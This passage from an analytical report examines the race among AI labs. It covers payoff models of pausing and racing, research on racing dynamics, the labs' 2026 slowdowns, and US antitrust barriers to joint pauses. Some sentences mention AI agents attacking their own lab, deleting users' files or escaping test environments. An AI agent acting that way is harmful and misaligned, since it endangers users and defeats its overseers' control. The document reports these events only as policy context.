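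The labs then need to trust each other, and the payoffs in the table determine how much. If lab A thinks lab B will pause with probability p, pausing earns A an average of 1 + 5p points and racing earns it 4 + p, so pausing is better only if p is above 75%. A lab that was 70% sure its rival would pause would still race, but it would pause if an inspector raised its confidence to 80%. A small penalty for racing also helps, since an expected fine of 1 point cuts the confidence needed from 75% to 50%.

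### A third lab outside the rule

Suppose a third lab, in a country where the rule does not apply, races regardless of what the other two do. It takes customers from labs that pause, and its racing leaves some of the danger in place. Together, these effects lower each pausing lab's payoff by x points. For simplicity, assume the third lab does not lower the payoffs of labs that race, so if the two labs under the rule both race, they still get 4 points each.

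| Points each pausing lab loses to the outsider (x) | Score if both pause | Expected fine needed if a lone racer gets 9 | Joint pause stable without a fine if a lone racer gets 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | More than 3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | More than 3.5 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | More than 4.5 | No |
| 3 | 3 | More than 6 | No |

If a pausing lab loses more than 1 point because of the outsider, trusting the other lab to pause is no longer enough, and the labs need a penalty again. If it loses more than 2 points, a large enough fine can still make both labs pause, but they would be better off racing and would have good reason to lobby against the rule. A government might still want the pause, because the points don't include harm to everyone else.

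### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can make up for less skill by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's enmity measures how much it minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

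More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If enmity is at its maximum, skill also ranges from 0 to 1, and no team knows any team's skill, even its own, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. When every team knows everyone's skill, the chance rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a skilled team that didn't need to take risks.

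*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which players' unsafe choices were linked to their position in the race and their opponents' behaviour. The researchers found these links in exploratory analysis and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives five conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate, and they fit the payoff tables closely. Developers cooperate more readily if they trust each other, if joint caution benefits them a lot (the 6), if being cautious alone does them little harm (the 1), if being reckless alone gains them little (the 9 or the 5), and if joint recklessness hurts everyone (the 4). Askell and her colleagues also think developers may believe their interests are more opposed than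 they are. If so, correcting that mistake could prevent some racing without legislation.

Researchers disagree about whether the danger itself deters racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not, because a global catastrophe would hurt a lab whichever competitor caused it, so the harm does not affect the lab's decision about whether to move first. It proposes holding the responsible lab liable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that danger can deter racing, because two labs that both hold back avoid the catastrophe. A joint pause becomes stable once the probability of catastrophe passes 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if the two are equally large. One commenter objected that a company's leader might value winning enormously, for instance in the hope that AI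 would cure ageing.

Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions. A lab cannot avoid the danger by stopping if it is sure its rival will build a dangerous model anyway, but it can if it thinks its rival might also stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, they can pace themselves, and racing forever is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and one firm cannot end the race by slowing down. In a worked example with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down briefly against a rival that always races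 earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit. Labs that also cared about harming the public would pace themselves at lower levels of risk. Secrecy makes pacing harder, though. If firms can hide their progress until they release a model, pacing at intermediate risk lasts only when the delay before release is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the time it takes to notice cheating.

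In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information made the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in that model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another. When labs can respond, information helps them detect cheating, though a leader who learns that a rival is close behind may still be tempted to cut precautions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one lab could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In the paper's scenario, three labs each spend half their computing power on making models more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule limiting all three to the pace that is best for them as a group would extend the period to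 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the other two would reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One lab's restraint would achieve 27% of the rule's reduction in risk.

Most of that fall comes from the danger the restrained lab no longer creates, which would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing. In the model, unilateral restraint lowers the risk somewhat, but hardly any of the reduction comes from rivals slowing down in response.

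The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers. Gan took the 75% starting risk from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model leaves out foreign labs and the money companies earn from existing products.

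The risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four, which is consistent with other work showing that more labs make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds that beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

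### Which game are the labs in?

Anthropic's policies suggest it fears being the only lab to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

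The company's June support for a slowdown also depended on other leading labs joining. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the company's support was "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Neither document shows which game Anthropic is in, because pausing alone against a racing rival scores 1 in both tables. A lab that wanted a joint pause and a lab that planned to cheat on one would both offer to slow down if others did. Only the lab that planned to cheat would keep racing after it was sure its rivals had stopped, and nobody has yet seen a lab in that position.

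Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", which indicates he thinks a lab loses a lot by pausing alone. If the leading American labs are three months apart, six weeks is half of that gap. But a lab need not lose the full six weeks, since it can continue other work during the pause. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale work that will recover part of the time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

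Rivals did not visibly slow their releases to match one another. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), soon after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are weak evidence for the prisoner's dilemma. A company may finish training a model long before releasing it, and Google had no way to check how long OpenAI's pause would last, so even a lab willing to join a reliable pause might have carried on.

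OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down voluntarily, though no lab has yet tried a year-long pause. Their slowdowns are evidence against a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would have paused. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Freedom Bunker reports that in November Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. A lab suffers some of the harm from its own accidents, so it has a selfish reason to stop when one looks likely. OpenAI's August pauses followed an attack by its own agents.

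#### The race to the top

Amodei also argues that good practice spreads without a law, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He says he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of that practice. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media, and he thinks a lab that is not in the lead can also have this effect, though less strongly.

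Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of one company following another. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that after Anthropic committed to them, Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too. But thezvi says the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That would weaken Amodei's evidence, although a rival that believed the candidates might still copy the practice.

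Practices that put little burden on a lab will spread most easily this way. A lab can let in evaluators without delaying a product, but a long pause withholds the better models its customers want. Hiring could still help if the people a lab needs were less willing to join one that raced alone. That would lower the lone racer's score in the payoff tables and might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

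Public appeals seem to do less. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt. The letter had essentially no effect on the pace of development, according to *What's Happening Now*. Musk signed it in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

### "Others will do it anyway"

The same reasoning can excuse any lab. OpenAI can say that Anthropic would build the model anyway, Anthropic can say it of Google, and all three can say it of China. If everyone accepts this excuse, all the labs race and none can be blamed. An arms dealer could likewise say that the customer would just buy the weapons elsewhere.

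The excuse is also only partly true. It would be completely true only if rivals would build an equally dangerous model just as soon. In Gan's model they would not, so one lab's restraint still reduces the risk from 75% to 57%. In practice, a leader that stopped might delay the frontier by the few months by which it leads the next lab. A common rule could achieve a far longer delay, but even a few months could matter if safety researchers used them well.

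The labs' better reply is that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. Amodei says he founded Anthropic on the theory that the total risk from AI could be lower with the company than without it, but he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He also considers its own standards "woefully inadequate". Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Even if Amodei is right, his theory justifies staying near the frontier, which a lab can do without going as fast as it can.

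A lab that really believes others will keep developing frontier AI even if it pauses has a strong reason to support a law that stops every lab. It should also accept inspections and penalties for itself, because its rivals have no more reason to trust it than it has to trust them.

### What a rule would need

#### Coverage

A rule must cover every lab near the frontier, including those that do not want to slow down. If it bound Anthropic and OpenAI but left out Meta, Meta would be like the third lab in the example above. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei regards legislation as the only way to get every company to comply. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that government rules can destroy economic value or coerce companies that doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. That is a reason to confine the rule to the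 few labs at the frontier.

Regulation must also limit the speed of development, including work on unreleased models. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. But the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every lab raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power but remained free to race, the labs would put all the rest into making models more capable, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

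#### Verification

Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date of its delayed training run and the new one, as Tech Trenches points out. The newsletter does note one reason to believe the company. Anthropic's October filing already said that the company had recently decided to delay pretraining by "more than a month", and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. (That disclosure would also badly weaken any claim that the prospectus had hidden the delay from investors.)

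A pause on large training runs is easier to check than most corporate promises, since these runs occupy big data centres for weeks. Inspectors could compare a lab's records with its chip activity and electricity use. They would find it harder to tell whether a smaller experiment was meant to make models safer or more capable. They would also need permission to report their findings to a regulator.

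Musk has suggested that labs review one another's models before release, according to Sharma. These reviews would inform the rival labs that need reassurance, but they could not detect secret training, and they would show each lab how its rivals' progress compared with its own. An independent inspector who reported only whether a lab had followed the rule would reveal much less and avoid some of the antitrust risk of rivals sharing plans.

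#### Penalties

Present fines look far too small to deter a lab from breaking a pause. If breaking one would earn the lab $10 billion and regulators had an even chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be about $2.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's sales.

The directors' duty not to break the law for profit also helps deter cheating, as would the prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill. If regulators could also block the use and release of any model trained in breach of the rule, a lab that raced ahead alone would lose much of its lead, and a smaller fine might be enough to deter it.

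#### Chinese and open-weight developers

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than any safety gained from oversight. In the example with the third lab, this means assuming that a pausing lab always loses a great deal to the outsider. The actual loss would depend on the size of the lead and the length of the pause.

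Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reports. The 60- to 90-day wait he proposes for new models would use up at most half of a six-month lead. But the wait would apply again to each much more capable model, so two waits could erase that lead if each delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese labs did not slow down. A pause of a year or two would be much harder to defend without China's agreement.

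Amodei would protect the lead by keeping American export controls on advanced chips. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if Chinese labs had to advance the frontier themselves.

China might also have its own reasons to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the more uncertain the outcome of the race, the less a country gains by cutting back on safety. So far China's public response has been hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. They could use it to warn each other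 after an accident, but not to verify that anyone had stopped training.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No regulator can recall a model once people have copied it, so a rule would have to apply before publication. American law can impose such a rule on American developers. It could also forbid American cloud companies to host a Chinese model that broke the rule, but people could still run copies on their own machines.

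In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But labs publish late and keep some research private. What they do publish also reaches competitors abroad, whom the model leaves out.

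## Antitrust law and agreements between rivals to slow down

A lab that fears pausing alone could ask its rivals to pause with it. US antitrust law treats some agreements between rivals as useful cooperation and others as cartels, so it is only a partial barrier to a joint slowdown. Labs can share safety research quite freely, but they probably can't agree to limit how fast they train new models. Much of what they might want to do together carries a legal risk somewhere between those two.

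### What section 1 forbids

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, has outlawed every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the Act only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes but normally does so only for secret schemes such as bid-rigging. Customers can sue for three times their loss plus lawyers' fees, and each company in a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount.

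A company breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act only by agreeing with someone else, so it may slow down on its own and hope that its rivals follow. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), telephone customers sued the big regional phone companies for staying out of one another's territories. They cited a newspaper interview in which one chief executive said that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The US Supreme Court dismissed the suit because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough.

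But courts can infer an agreement without a signed document or a secret meeting. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked each to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for films that his cinemas had already shown. Although there was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed this with one another, the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor knew the others had received the same invitation and then went along with the plan.

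A chief executive who publicly invites rivals to slow down has reason to worry about antitrust law even if none of them accepts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act against the invitation alone. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had offered on an earnings call to end a price war with his only major rival. Private plaintiffs cannot sue over a rejected invitation under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because there is no agreement.

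### How courts treat safety as a defence

Courts judge agreements between rivals by one of two standards. Under the per se rule, an agreement is automatically illegal. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and caused a loss, and the judge will not consider justifications for it. This rule applies to price-fixing, dividing up markets, and limits on output that are not part of a larger productive project.

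Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then argue that it also benefits competition, such as by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court applied this standard to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league cannot exist without some common rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

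A lab would naturally argue that a joint slowdown makes AI safer, but the Supreme Court has twice rejected defences of that kind. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous designs. In 1978 the Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that companies may defend a restriction by arguing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that "competition itself is unreasonable".

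FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990) involved about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay. In 1983 they refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The Court assumed that the old fees had been too low and that the increase had improved the defence of poor clients, but it still held that the boycott was automatically illegal.

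Some safety arguments can succeed. A lab could argue that a joint standard improves the product by giving customers agents that are less likely to delete their files. It would have more trouble citing a pandemic or a collapse of the internet, because most of that harm would fall on members of the public, whether or not they had bought anything from a lab. Amodei's reasons for slowing down mainly concern this kind of public harm. They also resemble the engineers' argument, since he thinks that competition itself makes the labs careless.

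The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of several unnamed experts on an AI slowdown. One thinks *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others expect the rule of reason to accommodate genuine safety work. Both views can be right, because much safety work does not harm competition.

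### Three possible agreements

If the labs jointly funded research on how agents escape from test environments and warned one another about attacks and weaknesses, a court would almost certainly weigh the harms against the benefits, and it would find many benefits. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as the law-firm article *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, on Mondaq, explains. The labs could follow that model as long as they did not discuss prices, costs or strategic plans.

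Rivals can use even joint research to hide an agreement to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls and had agreed that none would install new equipment before the others. The defendants settled without admitting this and promised not to restrain one another's work on the technology. AI labs that shared safety research would therefore be wise to let each lab pursue its own research and set its own release dates.

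An agreement between rivals to require a common test before release is harder to judge. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of an agreement covering models that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate. A developer whose model reached that rate would have to obtain specified alignment certifications before developing it further or releasing it. This resembles an industry safety standard, and courts usually weigh the harms and benefits of such standards.

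Standards can also shut out competitors. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner and that gas companies then would not supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), steel conduit makers had packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, although many governments routinely adopted the code.

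An AI test would carry less antitrust risk if an independent body ran it, smaller developers could take it on the same terms, and its thresholds were tied to measurable dangers. The risk would be lowest if the body only published the results and each lab decided for itself whether to release its model. If the labs promise one another to withhold every model that fails, the arrangement starts to look like a joint refusal to sell. But without that promise, a lab could still release a model that failed.

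The riskiest agreement would be a joint cap on the computing power each lab uses for training. Suppose the labs agree that for one year none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A judge could well treat this as a bare limit on output and hold it automatically illegal. The labs would answer that computing power is an input, that a smaller training run might still produce a better product, and that courts should not automatically condemn a kind of agreement they have hardly seen before.

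The labs might win that argument and still lose the case. The harm would be easy to show, because the cap would be meant to keep better models off the market longer than competition would allow. Its main benefit would be more time for safety research, but to claim that benefit the labs would have to argue that competition moves too fast, as the engineers effectively did.

| Agreement | Likely legal standard | Main legal risk | Effect on speed |
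|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Weighing of harms and benefits | Members exchange release plans or restrict one another's research | Little or none |
| Common test before release | Probably weighing, if open and objective | A joint refusal to release, or a test that excludes rivals | Moderate |
| Joint cap on training compute | Probably automatic illegality | A limit on output | Large |

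Shared research is the legally safest form of cooperation because each lab still decides how fast to go, but for the same reason it would do little to end a race. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to the agreements that would slow the labs most, though it is a weak reason not to share information about dangerous models.

### The subscribers' suit

The first test of these rules came on 18 September 2026, when four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). The users live in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

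The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow AI progress below the pace competition would have produced, and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription. According to The Korea Times, their main evidence is Amodei's 12 September essay and the same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreeing with it. They also say the coordination began to take shape in July, and cite the employees' open letter and its reference to competitive pressure.

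The plaintiffs object to AI companies deciding among themselves how to handle the technology's dangers. They do not deny those dangers, and their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned of disaster if companies control AI safety through "private self-serving agreements". They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

The suit's main weakness is its evidence of an agreement. Saying that the industry needs to pace the frontier does not commit a company to a date, a limit or a delay. In Interstate Circuit, by contrast, the distributors changed their contracts after receiving the manager's letter. Google and Anthropic released new models in the weeks after this suit, which is hard to reconcile with a firm agreement to hold back. A vaguer agreement to slow the growth of capabilities could still exist, and the plaintiffs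 can point to contact between the companies. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But the companies would probably talk about safety even without an agreement to slow down.

Damages would also be hard to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show which better models they would have received without the agreement, and when. Suppose they convinced a jury that a six-month slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million people's subscriptions by $2 a month each. The loss would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. That is a small sum for these companies, but business customers spend much more than individual subscribers and could bring their own claims.

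The first dispute in court was over whether SpaceXAI could split from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That decision did not settle whether the labs had an agreement, and press reports up to that date mention no ruling on that question.

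### Ways for the labs to protect themselves

#### Joint research under the 1984 Act

Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research. The Act requires courts to weigh a research venture's harms against its benefits. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs who win can recover only their actual loss. In the example, that would reduce the award from $360 million to $120 million.

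The law firm Holland & Knight considers the National Cooperative Research and Production Act only partial protection for agreements to slow down. The Act does not cover deals that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information. It could therefore cover a joint laboratory for alignment research, but not a promise to train fewer models outside it. Since 2004 the Act has also protected organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

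#### Review letters and guidance

Labs can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 the department told six drug companies, including Eli Lilly, that it would not challenge their sharing of information about facilities for making COVID-19 antibodies. The companies had promised not to exchange information about prices. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions.

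A letter offers useful but limited protection. The department can change its mind, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue. The Mondaq article notes that agency guidance may persuade a judge in a private case but binds only the agencies' own enforcement decisions.

The Justice Department seems willing to help. Its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in March that he wanted to give businesses clearer guidance on collaborations, according to Eichelberger's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (2026). In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he also warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing. After Amodei's essay, Stanley Woodward, who by then ran the antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The labs could use a meeting to ask about a common test,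 where the law is least clear.

#### A waiver from Congress

Only Congress can reliably remove the risk of damages. An agency can promise not to sue, but it cannot take away the right to sue that Congress gave customers. To stop suits like the subscribers', the waiver that Amodei wants from "the US government" would have to be a statute. It would also have to override state antitrust laws, under which customers could otherwise bring much the same claim.

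An existing statute, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, comes close to covering an agreement to pause. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, with officials supervising the meetings, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for medical supplies. But Congress meant the section for preparedness and for expanding supply, so an agreement to develop less AI would not fit it well.

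American antitrust waivers do not apply abroad. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Labs that sell in Europe would need to consider whether the Commission would treat a joint limit on AI capabilities the same way.

#### A government mandate

If a law orders every lab to slow down, the labs do not need to agree on anything. In Fisher v. City of Berkeley (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' claim that a rent-control ordinance amounted to price-fixing, because the city alone had imposed the limit and the landlords were obeying it. A federal mandate on training would likewise protect the labs from antitrust claims over the conduct it required.

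Informal approval from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol said that federal officials knew of their plan and had encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that this did not make them immune, because they had not obtained the approval that Congress required. Likewise, if the president asked AI labs to coordinate, a voluntary accord with the White House would not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

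#### Joint lobbying

Antitrust law allows companies to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. This protection, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In Noerr, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hold back the trucking industry.

The doctrine would protect labs that jointly asked Congress for a compulsory pause, and it probably also protects the employees' July letter. It would not protect a joint pause meant to pressure Congress. The Washington lawyers in the 1990 case tried that defence and lost because they had pressed for a change in the law by refusing to work.

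| Protection | What it covers | Can the government still sue? | Can customers still win damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 research Act | Joint research that leaves members' other work alone | Yes | Yes, but only their actual loss if the partners gave notice |
| Justice Department letter | The plan the labs described | Yes, though the department rarely would | Yes, three times their loss |
| Statutory waiver | Whatever Congress lists | Not over listed conduct | Only if Congress allows it |
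| Federal mandate | What the law requires | Not over required conduct | Not over required conduct |
| Noerr-Pennington | Joint lobbying | Not over lobbying | Not over lobbying |

Labs thus have more options than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller makes a similar point about collective safety work in general in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But of these options, only a statute would protect a joint cap on training.

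### Is a waiver a licence for a cartel?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety discussions between labs "or at least enable" them, and thought it could enable them without taking part. AI companies later seem to have asked for more. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

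Officials of both parties were unenthusiastic about the proposal. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, replied that existing law already deals with dangerous products. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has investigated OpenAI, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

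The experts consulted by the Chamber of Commerce were nearly as hostile to a special statute, but several wanted guidance or quick review letters. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, did not see why real safety work would need an exemption. He is right about sharing information about threats and weaknesses, but his argument does not help a lab that wants its rivals to promise to stop training.

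Critics on the right and left go further and call the plan a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that labs spend enormous sums on training because each fears being overtaken, and that slowing down together would let them all cut that spending without falling behind. The article compares this with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which industries wrote codes of competition with government approval, and with railways that supported published prices because these exposed any railway that secretly charged less. It argues that evaluators inside the labs could expose cheating in the same way.

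From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but does not want the industry to police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A common speed limit would tend to preserve its lead. Smaller competitors object too. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies".

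These critics are right that a safety pact resembles a price cartel. Both try to stop members from breaking the agreement, and their payoff tables would look much the same. But the public gains when a member of a price cartel cheats, whereas it may be much worse off when a member of a pact against reckless training does. A judge or regulator can't tell the two apart by the structure of the agreement, and so has to look at what the members are restraining and who benefits.

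A narrow, supervised waiver could answer much of the objection. Congress could limit it to tests and incident reports, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, require officials to attend and keep records, and make it expire after a year or two. Congress could also open the waiver to smaller developers and leave customers free to sue over anything it doesn't cover. An ordinary cartel would accept few of those terms. The version that does not require the government to take part is much less reassuring, and Amodei would have a stronger case if he asked for mandatory supervision.

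Supervision only works if the supervisors are independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which makes Anthropic a large client of the company checking it. Banks and listed companies also pay for their own audits, but regulators oversee those auditors and can punish them.

A waiver that covered only safety conversations would mainly reassure lawyers and discourage weak lawsuits, because most of those conversations are already legal. It would not cover an agreement to stop training, which is what the law is most likely to forbid. A waiver broad enough to cover that agreement would be the broad exemption that Ferguson and Hawley oppose.

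### A waiver permits restraint, a mandate requires it

Even a broad antitrust waiver would not require any lab to pause, and Meta, for example, could refuse to sign a pause agreement. A waiver might help labs that already wanted to pause and trusted one another, but it would do very little to stop a lab that wanted to race.

Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective way to pace development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative). If regulators could block training, as he proposed in November, the labs would not need to negotiate a cap with one another, and customers would have no private agreement to sue over.

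The mandate would lose that advantage if the government let the labs set the cap themselves. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board immunity from antitrust law because its members competed in the market they regulated and no state official supervised them. The case concerned state regulation, but Congress would be wise to follow the same principle. It could require an agency to consult the labs, their smaller rivals and their customers, and then set the cap itself.

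## Industries where a rule made restraint possible

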